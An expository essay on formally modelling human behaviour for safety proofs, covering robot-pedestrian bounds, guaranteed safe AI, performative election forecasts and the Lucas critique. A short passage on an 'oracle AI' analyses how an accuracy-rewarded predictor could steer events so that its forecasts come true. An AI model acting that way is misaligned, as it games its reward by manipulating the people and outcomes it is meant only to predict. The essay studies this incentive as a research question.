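# Whether human behavior and social systems can be formally modeled for safety proofs

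## What a safety proof has to assume about people

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system, such as a computer program, a circuit or a robot's controller, meets a stated requirement. Testing shows how the system behaved in the cases somebody tried, while a proof covers every case allowed by a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, often infinitely many. But the proof holds only for the model. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) note in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that verification can show that a model is free of a given fault, but not that the model is realistic.

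The assumptions in a safety proof have to be realistic, which for a circuit mostly means getting the physics right. A proof about a delivery robot, an insulin pump or a bank's risk limit also needs realistic assumptions about people, who step into corridors, press the wrong button and change their plans when they hear a forecast. Economists and engineers have long argued over how well mathematics can describe human behavior. The argument now matters to AI safety too, because some researchers want powerful AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and many of those systems will work among people.

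### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped these proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI" and gave them a common structure. Developers of such a system derive a quantitative safety guarantee from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

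In the formal version, the specification assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the rule by which the system picks its actions) and a world model m. The number might be the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes this number or an interval that contains it, so a guarantee can be absolute ("never") or weaker ("with a probability below 1%"). Because m is an input, changing the pedestrian in the world model can change the number even if the robot's policy stays the same.

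Some requirements need no world model. "The controller never commands a wheel speed above 0.3 meters per second" relates the program's inputs to its outputs, so a verifier can check it from the code alone. "The robot never drives into anyone" describes an outcome that depends on the brakes, the floor, the sensor delay and the person coming the other way, none of which are in the code. Most of what people want from a safe machine concerns outcomes like this, so the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Building such models is still a research problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions and describes sound abstractions of physical laws, one way to build them, as challenging to construct.

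### Soundness and precision

A world model can be true without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, uses temperature as an example. A model that predicts the temperature will stay below 50 is correct whether the temperature is 12 or 49. Predicting exactly 21.4 would give an engineer far more information, but the prediction would almost always be wrong.

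A safety proof first needs a sound model, meaning that nothing happens that the model rules out. A model is more precise the less it allows beyond what really happens. A sound overapproximation allows every outcome that can really happen, and perhaps others. If none of the outcomes it allows is harmful, no real outcome is harmful either, so a safety proof about the model also holds for the world. But a harmful outcome in the model may never occur in reality, and then the proof fails, or the machine brakes, unnecessarily.

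A sound model can be too conservative to be useful. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) describes a driver-assistance system that computes every position the car could reach within the next 500 milliseconds and checks whether a detected object lies in that region. This works below 35 miles per hour, but at higher speeds the region grows so large that the system would interfere constantly.

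### One pedestrian, five treatments

Suppose a delivery robot drives down a corridor as a pedestrian walks toward it. The robot's designers can predict what she will do, assume only that her behavior stays within certain bounds, or assume that she follows her incentives. They can also allow for any behavior at all, or choose a task in which her behavior doesn't matter, such as making deliveries when the corridor is empty.

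A predictive model forecasts what a person will do, or with what probability. One common method, conformal prediction, turns a forecasting program's past errors into a safety margin. To keep a robot clear of a pedestrian, for example, designers might record 99 walks, note the largest gap between forecast and actual position in each, and sort the gaps. For a 95% guarantee, they take the 95th smallest. If that is 0.4 meters, the robot keeps 0.4 meters clear of the forecast path, and the theorem guarantees that the next walk will stay within that margin with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee holds even if the forecasting program is poor, although the margin will then be wide, but it assumes that the next walk comes from the same source as the recorded ones.

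A robot's presence can break that condition. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) notes that people react differently to robots than to each other, so recordings of corridors without robots are misleading. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, show that recording people around a robot can also fail. Designers make the recordings before the robot has a safety margin. Once they add the margin, the robot drives more cautiously and people respond differently, so the recorded errors no longer describe their behavior and the guarantee no longer holds. Binny and Dixit propose recording again under the new margin, recomputing it, and repeating. They prove that this process settles if each change of margin leads, through people's reactions, to a smaller change in the next one. In their simulations, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over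 other conformal methods, though the "people" were simulated agents with their own planning programs. Prescribing a probability distribution for the errors doesn't avoid the problem, since a wrong model or a shift in conditions can invalidate the resulting uncertainty regions, according to *CoCoNav* (2026).

The theorem allows for 5 in 100 pedestrians outside the margin, so voiding the proof takes a run of them rather than one, or evidence that different people now use the corridor. By then the robot may have been relying on a false assumption for weeks.

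A behavior bound limits what the pedestrian may do and leaves everything inside the limit open. Mitsch and his coauthors worked this case out in full, with proofs in a theorem prover, a program that checks each logical step. Their pedestrian may turn, stop, double back or head straight for the robot. The only restriction is that she moves continuously and no faster than a top speed V. The robot may accelerate only while its distance d from her satisfies

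d > v²/2b + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions of its controller. The robot's own braking distance is v²/2b, and V·v/b is the ground the pedestrian covers in the meantime. The rest allows for what both of them do before the controller can act, including the extra speed the robot may have gained by then.

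This model treats the pedestrian's velocity as nondeterministic, which means it specifies a set of possible behaviors without giving them probabilities, and the proof must cover every one. One line of the model's code assigns her any velocity, and the next discards those above V. A probabilistic model of the same corridor might give "walks on along the wall" 97% and "lunges at the robot" 0.01%, and a verifier could then weigh each behavior by its probability. The nondeterministic proof has to cover the lunge however rare it is, so it doesn't depend on anyone estimating that probability correctly.

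A model can also combine probabilities with worst-case assumptions. In the formal definition of guaranteed safe AI, a world model returns a set of probability distributions, and the verifier must check each of them. Dalrymple and his coauthors suggest using nondeterminism for people because they doubt that a model of human behavior can be both interpretable and highly accurate. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) combines the two differently. Its method drops the moves that a predictive model rates as very unlikely and treats all the others alike. In one example, the model contains two places the walker might be heading for, and he walks straight between them. A planner that relies on the exact probabilities may plan an unsafe path with high confidence. The 2019 method depends less on the exact probabilities,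 and it blocks less of the room than the full worst case would.

With a bound on the pedestrian's speed, it can be proved with certainty, not just to some probability, that the robot's distance from her stays above zero while it is moving. She can still walk into it once it has stopped, which does not violate the theorem. To meet this guarantee, the robot has to move more slowly than it would around stationary obstacles. With 1.25 meters of clearance, a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 meter per second squared and decides every 0.05 seconds can travel at up to 1.48 meters per second past obstacles that never move. If the obstacles may move at 1 meter per second, Mitsch and colleagues get a limit of 0.77. The same formula gives about 0.45 for a jogger at 2 meters per second and 0.29 for a runner at 3.

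If a single measured speed exceeds V, this proof no longer applies, so the assumption is unusually easy to check. The robot can run a monitor, a small program that compares measured speeds with the model and triggers braking at the first violation. But the monitor may detect a violation too late for the robot to stop in time. Suppose the designers set V at 1 meter per second and a jogger rounds the corner at 2 meters per second, 1.25 meters away. A robot moving at 0.77 meters per second would have to be about 1.8 meters from the jogger to stop before they meet, even if it braked at once.

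Proving that the robot will deliver the parcel requires a stronger assumption about people than proving that it will avoid a collision. A maximum speed doesn't rule out a person standing in the way forever. To prove that a robot can get across an intersection, Mitsch and his coauthors also had to assume a minimum speed, which ensures that whoever is crossing eventually clears the way.

An incentive assumption replaces the limit with a motive, namely that people choose what serves them best. In the corridor, a plausible motive is that the pedestrian would rather stop than be hit. If she walks at 1 meter per second, needs half a second to react and can slow down at 1 meter per second squared, she needs one meter to stop. The robot therefore has to leave one more meter of clearance, and the proof shows that once it has stopped, she has room to stop too. Assuming she wants to avoid a collision,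 she will use that room, so she won't even walk into a parked robot. This conclusion doesn't hold for a man who is reading his phone, even though he also doesn't want to be hit, or for a teenager who enjoys making the robot brake.

A model can also predict people's movements from their goals. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy et al., 2018) tests this with a small drone that flies around a walking person. The model assumes that she takes the most direct way to her goal. It gives each possible step a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is higher the shorter the remaining route. At β = 0 the predicted steps are random, and as β grows the model expects her to keep more closely to the shortest path. The planner accepts routes with a collision probability of up to 1%. In one example, she steps around a coffee spill that the drone's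 sensors have not detected. This is sensible, but the model only takes the length of her route into account, and with a fixed high β it still predicts that she will walk through the spill. The paper therefore treats β as a measure of how well the model predicts her movements. The program re-estimates β at every step, and when she leaves the expected path, the forecast covers a wider area and the drone keeps its distance. This adjusts the forecast during operation, but the model still assumes that she does not react to the drone.

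An any-behavior guarantee holds whatever the people concerned do. Dalrymple and his coauthors place this option at the top of their scale of world models, where there is no model and the specification is proved for every possible world. In the corridor, this leaves little to prove about collisions. The distance required by the formula grows with V, even when the robot is standing still. With 1.25 meters of clearance, the robot must not start moving at all once V passes about 12.5 meters per second. It is still possible to prove properties of the machine itself, such as the limit of 0.3 meters per second on its wheel commands. That limit holds however a person moves, but proving it usually still requires assuming that nobody tampers with the robot.

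Choosing a task in which people do not matter is often a good option. If the robot makes its rounds at night behind locked doors, the designers can use the proof for stationary obstacles, and the robot may drive at 1.48 meters per second instead of 0.77. The theorem is also stronger, because it rules out all collisions. The proof still needs a smaller assumption about people, that nobody is in the corridor. This assumption depends on the lock and on whoever holds the keys, and it fails if a cleaner enters the corridor during a late shift.

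### Judging an assumption about people

The same three questions apply to a corridor, a cockpit or a national economy: what the designers assumed about people, how often the assumption held, and what happened when it did not.

Answering the middle question means counting something different in each case: how many walks left the margin, how many people exceeded the top speed, how many chose against their supposed interest, or how many got through the locked door. Even small rates add up over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with a probability of at most p at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that decides 20 times a second takes 72,000 steps in an hour, so if p is one in a million, the lower bound for an hour is about 93%.

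If a jogger exceeds the assumed speed limit at the far end of the corridor, the robot is delayed by a few seconds, but at arm's length the jogger may get hurt. Much depends on whether the system detects the failure in time and has a safe way to respond. A delivery robot can brake and wait, but a car in moving traffic cannot simply switch off, which is why the guaranteed safe AI proposal pairs the monitor with a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state.

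## Election forecasts that change the vote

Voters see election forecasts, whereas the pedestrian in the corridor never sees the robot's forecast of her path. Some voters may stay home because the result looks settled, and others may turn out to help the candidate who is behind, so a forecast can change the vote it is about. Social scientists use the term reflexivity when a social outcome depends on what people believe or hear about it, including a model's prediction.

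A forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true because people heard it, and self-defeating if it fails because they heard it. The sociologist Robert Merton made the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" famous in a 1948 essay, with a bank run as an example. A false rumor that a bank is insolvent leads customers to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. The rumor then seems to have been right, so a prediction that came true may still have rested on a mistake. The investor George Soros, who popularized the word "reflexivity", applied the idea to financial markets. A rising share price makes it easier for a company to raise money, which improves its business and encourages traders to push the price higher. Soros concluded that markets can move away from equilibrium for long periods.

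### When a published forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, date the first formal reply to 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked when a public prediction can change events and still come true. They studied prices and found that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Herbert Simon took up the same question for elections that year.

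Let p be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share and V(p) the share she then receives. The forecast is correct if V(p) = p. Suppose that

V(p) = 0.55 − 0.3(p − 0.5)

In a hypothetical race, a candidate would get 55% of the vote if the forecast showed a tie, and each point above 50% in her forecast lowers her share by 0.3 points, perhaps because her supporters relax. If a forecaster publishes 55%, she gets 53.5%. If the forecaster publishes 53.5% instead, she gets 53.95%. The only forecast that matches the result is about 53.8%, the solution of p = 0.7 − 0.3p, where p is her forecast share written as a fraction.

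In this example, a forecast of 0% leads to a result of 70%, and a forecast of 100% leads to a result of 40%. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the result minus the forecast goes from plus 70 points to minus 60. If this gap never jumps, it must be zero somewhere, and there the forecast equals the result. The same holds for any continuous V, because a vote share can't leave the range from 0% to 100%. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

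Now suppose the candidate gets 60% of the vote if the forecast is below 50%, and 40% otherwise. This might happen if her party spends heavily on the race when she seems to be losing and spends elsewhere when she seems safe. No forecast can be correct, because one below 50% leads to 60% and any other leads to 40%.

V is never strictly continuous, because votes come in whole numbers, but when millions of voters each react at a slightly different point, the steps are too small to matter. If many people, or one powerful organization, react at the same threshold, the jump can be large enough that no correct forecast exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a real case of such a jump from Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help, and the actual graduation rate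 jumps at that cutoff. Markets can also lack a correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Where a correct forecast exists, there may be several. Suppose voters like to back a winner. If the forecast of a candidate's vote share is below 40%, the candidate gets 35%, and if it is above 60%, the candidate gets 65%. In between, the result is on the same side of 50% as the forecast but one and a half times as far away. This response is continuous, and forecasts of 35%, 50% and 65% all come true if published. By choosing between 35% and 65%, the forecaster would decide who wins. The forecast of 50% is also unstable. If the forecaster publishes 51%, the result is 51.5%, and if she keeps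 publishing the latest result, the numbers climb until they reach 65%.

The 1954 proofs also did not include a way to find a correct forecast. A forecaster who knew V could solve the equation, but each election reveals V at only one point, the forecast that voters saw.

### Performative prediction

A modern prediction program has many adjustable parameters and makes separate predictions for many people, such as each applicant's risk of defaulting on a loan. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the old question to such programs. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that people generate once the model is in use. D covers people who merely react to a prediction as well as those who deliberately game the model. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits a data point z. A model θ* is performatively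 stable if

θ* minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ*)

A stable model fits the data that result from its use at least as well as any other model would. Developers who retrain it on those data get the same model back. In the election example, p is the only parameter, and with squared error as the loss, the stable model is the forecast of 53.8%.

Developers commonly deal with shifting data by retraining again and again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if

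ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, meaning that when the parameters change by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The curvature γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upward around its lowest point, which ensures that a small change in the data moves the best fit only a little. The smoothness β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

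With squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition for the election forecast is that ε is below 1. In the first example, ε is 0.3. A forecaster who starts at 55% and always publishes the latest result gets 53.5%, 53.95% and 53.82%, each about 0.3 times as far from the correct forecast as the one before. If each extra point in the forecast lowered the candidate's result by 1.2 points instead, the sequence would run 55%, 49%, 56.2%, 47.6%, swinging further from the correct value of 52.3% each time. The repeated adjustment that Binny and Dixit proposed for a robot's safety margin also settles under the same kind of condition.

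Even if the data respond only weakly to a model's predictions, repeated retraining may not settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss has no curvature and retraining alternates forever between two extreme models, however weak the response.

Beyond the threshold, a stable model may exist but be infeasible to compute. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists don't expect a fast algorithm for that problem. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the parameters. It concerns models with many parameters, so it doesn't prevent forecasting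 a single vote share.

Farina and Perdomo get around both the threshold and the jumps by letting developers pick at random from a collection of models. The developers start with any "no-regret" learning method, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. If they save the model from every round and use one at random, the mixture is stable however people respond, up to an error that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

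The guarantee still allows large errors. In the election with the jump, suppose the forecaster always publishes the average of all past results. If the first result is 60%, her forecasts run 60%, 50%, 46.7%, 50%, 48%, 50% and approach 50%. In the long run, no single fixed forecast would have done better on the same results. But the candidate gets either 60% or 40% every time, so nearly every forecast misses by about ten points.

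*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves a related result about calibration, which requires that events with a forecast of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Randomized forecasts can get as close to perfect calibration as desired, however people respond, and a computer can find them efficiently. The paper also shows that such forecasts can be useless. In one example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and just above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. Announcing 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time and reduce the error to 0.01.

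So a forecaster paid for accuracy would do best to announce that an outcome is nearly certain, because the announcement would make it so. Treutlein and Hudson study this incentive in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, which considers an "oracle AI", a system whose predictions can influence the world. The oracle is rewarded by a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster without influence does best by reporting its true beliefs. When the forecaster does have influence, the rule doesn't guarantee that it will predict a fixed point, meaning a prediction that still matches its beliefs after being announced, as a related essay, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, explains.

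These learning methods also need many rounds. For the simplest requirement, that the average forecast match the average outcome, Perdomo's bound guarantees an error below five percentage points with 95% confidence after roughly 25,000 forecasts. That is a worst-case figure, but it assumes that people respond the same way throughout, and American presidential elections come every four years. The political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), argue that there are too few presidential elections even to judge how good the existing forecasts are.

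### Do forecasts move voters?

The most detailed experiments are in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020), which studies forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning. These forecasts spread widely in the American media before the 2016 election. A chance of winning looks far more decisive than a vote share. In the paper's example, an expected vote share of 55% corresponds to an 87% chance of winning.

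In the first study, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel read about an invented Senate race and saw a projected vote share, a chance of winning, or both. Those who saw "55% of the vote" expected the candidate to get 56.5%. Those who saw the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%. Of the people who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% confused the two measures and gave practically the same number as their estimate of the vote share. But about 93% of every group said they would vote.

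The second study therefore charged participants to vote. Over five rounds, 1,171 participants, each on one of two teams, could pay $1 to vote, which raised their team's chances, and they won or lost $2 depending on the result. Before deciding, they saw a chance of winning and a vote share, both of which the researchers had chosen at random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. The vote share had no detectable effect, but voters may still respond to it. Its estimated effect per point was nearly as large as that of the chance of winning, but much less certain because the displayed shares were all within ten points of even.

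The game also tested the assumption that players care only about money. With these stakes, such a player should vote only if the chance of casting the deciding vote is above 25%. The chance is almost never that high in a large group, yet many people voted. In a follow-up, telling players that their group had about 32 or about 512 members made no difference. They seem to have decided by roughly judging whether the race was open, so a model based only on payoffs would have predicted their behavior badly.

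It is disputed whether these effects have changed the result of a real election. In 2016, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, but she lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Pennsylvania by 0.7. Westwood and colleagues consider the effects they found large enough to matter in states that close. After the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight discussed their study on its podcast, they conceded in *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper* that their work can't settle whether forecasts were decisive.

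The inference from turnout to vote share is weak. In the game, players voted less when the forecast was lopsided, and the researchers found no evidence that it mattered which team was ahead. If turnout falls equally on both sides, the vote shares don't change. Suppose 52% of the electorate prefers the leading candidate and turnout is 60%. If only her supporters' turnout drops by 3.4 points, her share falls to about 50.5%, but if both sides' turnout drops by that much, it stays at 52%. Westwood and colleagues argue that the effect in 2016 was uneven because forecasts appeared mostly in media with liberal audiences. That is plausible, but the game did not test it.

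Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. In American field experiments, phone calls saying that a race was close raised turnout among those who answered, while postcards with such messages had no measurable effect, perhaps because few people read them.

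Researchers also disagree about which way forecasts push people's choices. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found a bandwagon effect, in which voters move toward a party that is gaining in the polls, but no underdog effect, in which they sympathize with the losing side. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, found both, and linked the bandwagon effect to quick, superficial judgment and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness. If both effects occur, V may rise in one election and fall in another.

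Traders may react faster than voters. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives, because partial counts had biased its estimates. On the betting market PredictIt, the odds of the Republicans keeping the House rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Little else was happening in the markets at that hour, so the false forecast probably moved these prices.

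### What a proof would need to know about the response

To prove that a published forecast will be nearly correct, one needs a limit L on the steepness of V that is below 1 and holds for every forecast the system might publish. Such a limit also rules out jumps in V. With this limit, a single election is enough to bound the distance between the published forecast p and the self-fulfilling one, which is at most |V(p) − p|/(1 − L). If a forecast misses by 1.5 points and L is 0.3, the self-fulfilling forecast was at most about 2.1 points away. If the best defensible limit is 0.9, it may have been up to 15 points away.

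A safety proof would require an upper limit on how much a forecast could change the vote in the next real election, and no experiment so far has established one. The studies estimate average effects, mostly in games and hypothetical elections. Voters may also respond differently in the next election, since they remember how the last forecast turned out.

A more modest requirement is that publishing the forecast must not change the winner. Suppose a candidate would get 55% if nobody published anything, and publication can move her share by at most 4 points. Then she gets at least 51% and wins whatever the forecast is, even if V jumps. The 4-point limit is a bound on behavior, like the pedestrian's top speed. It can be too loose to guarantee the winner of a close race, much as the top speed can be too loose to let a robot move in a narrow corridor. The limit is also much harder to check than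 a walking speed, which a sensor can measure, because nobody can observe the same election both with and without the forecast.

The remaining option is to keep the forecast private until the polls close. A proof of its accuracy then needs no response function, but it must assume that nobody leaks the forecast.

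## Inflation, unemployment and the Lucas critique

Unlike an election forecaster, who can keep a forecast private until the polls close, a government can't hide its economic policy from the people who live under it. They see prices, taxes and interest rates and plan accordingly. Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s, when a statistical relation between inflation and unemployment broke down after governments came to rely on it.

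The relation between inflation and unemployment is called the Phillips curve, after A. W. Phillips, who in 1958 published a study of British wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1957. Wages had risen faster in years of low unemployment. By the 1960s, the large forecasting models contained equations of this kind, and economists used them to work out how much inflation a country would have to accept for a given cut in unemployment.

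Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman objected that workers and firms care about what money will buy. Low unemployment pushes inflation above the rate people expect, and if this continues, they come to expect higher inflation. Keeping unemployment low then requires inflation to rise further. On this view, permanently higher inflation doesn't permanently lower unemployment.

In the United States, unemployment averaged 3.5% in 1969 and consumer prices rose by 5.5%. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5%. A stable curve implied that inflation would be lower than in 1969, but it was 9.1%. The estimated curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation but missed the shift that followed.

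Expectations were probably only part of the cause, since oil prices also soared in those years. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2008) estimates that changes in the US Federal Reserve's inflation target explain at most 40 to 50% of the rise in inflation in the 1970s.

### Why the estimates depend on the policy

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, turned the objection into a general argument about models used to choose policies. He wrote the models of the time as

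y′ = F(y, x, θ, e)

where y describes the economy in one period and y′ in the next, x contains the variables that the government controls, such as tax rates, and e is a random shock. The parameters θ describe behavior, for example how much of an extra dollar households spend, and economists estimate them from past data. To evaluate a policy, they fed the planned values of x into the model and left θ as it was.

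But people make the decisions behind θ with the future in mind. How much of a tax rebate a family spends depends on whether it expects another one next year. If the government changes the way it sets x, the family's best decision changes, and so does θ. Lucas therefore described policy as a rule with parameters λ and a random disturbance η, and made behavior depend on that rule:

x = G(y, λ, η)

y′ = F(y, x, θ(λ), e)

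Data from a period with one rule show θ(λ) only for that rule, much as an election shows how voters respond to only one forecast. The argument that such estimates don't carry over to a new rule became known as the Lucas critique.

A model can therefore forecast well for years and still wrongly predict the effects of a new policy, because θ is stable under a fixed policy rule but can change when the rule does. Lucas thought forecasters' habits already suggested that θ drifts. They kept re-estimating their equations, corrected them after a run of errors, and rarely used data from before 1947.

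One of his examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new equipment. Earlier estimates had assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent, but a credit that will soon disappear gives them a reason to buy now. Lucas considered a credit available for one year at a time, with gaps of five years on average. In his calculation, switching it on raises the capital stock that firms want about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit of the same size does. He expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller after accounting for delivery delays.

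Policy can also change the slope of the Phillips curve. In Lucas's model, a seller sees the price of her own product but not the general price level. When her price rises unexpectedly, she has to guess how much of the rise is special to her market, because only that part makes it worthwhile to produce more. Her best guess is the fraction

τ²/(σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value. If the two are equal, she treats half of the surprise as special to her market. If erratic policy triples σ², she treats only a quarter of it that way, and output responds half as strongly to the same surprise. Inflation that everyone expects has no effect on output at all.

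Lucas traced the idea to earlier work by Frank Knight, Friedman and John Muth. Muth had introduced rational expectations, the assumption that people forecast with the true probabilities, given what they know. Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo, two founders of econometrics, had made related arguments in 1938 and 1944.

### A guarantee that fails in year three

Suppose a central bank has kept inflation close to 2% for decades. Everyone expects 2%, because the bank always steers back to it. Economists fit a curve to the data and get

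inflation = 2 − 0.5(u − 5)

where u is the unemployment rate in percent. The government now wants to hold unemployment at 3%. According to the equation, this costs 3% inflation every year. A verifier can easily prove in this model that inflation will stay at or below 4%, with a full point to spare.

But the 2 in the equation stands for expected inflation, and the true relation is

inflation = expected inflation − 0.5(u − 5)

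As long as everyone expects 2% inflation, the two equations fit the data equally well, however many years the data cover. Suppose that once the bank stops steering inflation back to 2%, people expect last year's rate instead. With unemployment at 3%, inflation then rises by one point each year, from 3% in the first year to 4% in the second, 5% in the third and 12% in the tenth. The proof is still valid in the model, but actual inflation exceeds the guaranteed limit from the third year on.

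A monitor like the robot's would give little warning. Inflation would match the model's prediction exactly in the first year and be one point above it in the second, which is still within the guarantee and easy to mistake for noise. The government also has no equivalent of braking, because bringing inflation from 5% back to 2% would take three years of 7% unemployment, cancelling out the three years at 3% unemployment.

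A sound proof would need a limit on how fast expectations can change. Suppose each year people close at most a quarter of the gap between what they expected and what happened. Expected inflation then rises by at most a quarter of a point a year, and inflation stays at or below 4% for five years. But the policy itself can change this behavior bound. If the government announces its plan, people can adjust their expectations without waiting for the data. And if they know the government will hold unemployment at 3% whatever happens, no expectation can be right, because inflation will be one point above any rate they all expect.

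### Models built on preferences and technology

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from "deep" parameters that they expected policy not to change, such as how patient people are or how much a machine adds to output. In a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, households and firms plan ahead (dynamic) in the face of random shocks (stochastic), and prices adjust until those plans are compatible (general equilibrium). The Federal Reserve Board, the European Central Bank and many other central banks have built such models.

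A small version, which McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, use as an illustration, has three equations:

y = expected y′ − (1/γ)(i − expected p′)

p = κy + β · expected p′ + s

i = φp

Here y is output, p is inflation and i is the interest rate, all measured as deviations from their long-run levels, and a prime marks the next period. The first equation describes households, who spend less when interest rates are high compared with expected inflation. The second describes firms, which raise prices when demand is strong, when they expect inflation, or when a shock s raises their costs. The third is the central bank's rule. φ is the only parameter the bank chooses, so economists who want to evaluate a stricter rule raise φ, hold γ, κ and β fixed, and recalculate what people would expect.

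For example, let γ = 1, κ = 0.25 and β = 1, and suppose a cost shock of one point fades by half each period. The shock raises inflation by 1 point if φ is 1.5, but by only 0.57 points if φ is 3. Expected inflation for the next period also falls, from 0.5 points to 0.29, because people know the bank has become stricter. An equation that kept the old expectations would not account for this fall.

The method depends on κ staying the same, and κ reflects how often firms change their prices. Many DSGE models assume that a fixed share of firms can reset their prices each quarter. But leaving a price unchanged costs a firm more when inflation is high, so firms have a reason to reset more often. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez tested the assumption on 184 quarters of American data by letting parameters such as this share drift. The estimated time between price changes fell in the 1960s, when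 inflation was rising, and lengthened again from the late 1970s. Wages also became less rigid when inflation was high.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez acknowledge that their estimates are imprecise and that their method may mistake changes in the size of the shocks for changes in behavior. Drift can also be a sign that the model is wrong in some other way. Either explanation is a problem for a safety proof, which relies on the parameter holding under the new policy. They also recall Leonid Hurwicz's 1962 point that whether a parameter counts as structural depends on which changes one has in mind. People's patience, for example, may stay the same under a new interest rate rule but change with a pension reform.

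Even if every parameter is constant, more than one model may fit the data. *A Note on the Identification Step* (2026) rechecks an example with two models of how firms finance their costs. Both fit the data equally well under the existing interest rate rule, but their predictions differ if the central bank stops responding to output. More data from under the existing rule would not show which model is right.

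### How large is the effect?

According to *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, many Keynesian economists, whose models were Lucas's main target, rejected the critique as a general principle of little relevance to actual modeling and supported this view with statistical studies. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) reviewed every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique. They also presented the British public's demand for money as a counterexample.

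A lack of evidence may mean that the effect is small or that the usual tests can't detect it. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, investigated this with simulated economies in which people look ahead, so the critique applies by construction. Each simulation ran for 240 quarters, and the central bank switched to a new rule halfway through. Rudebusch based the rules on estimates of how the Federal Reserve had behaved before and after about 1980. In one pair of rules, the bank raised the interest rate by 1.1 points for each extra point of inflation before the switch and by 2.1 points after it.

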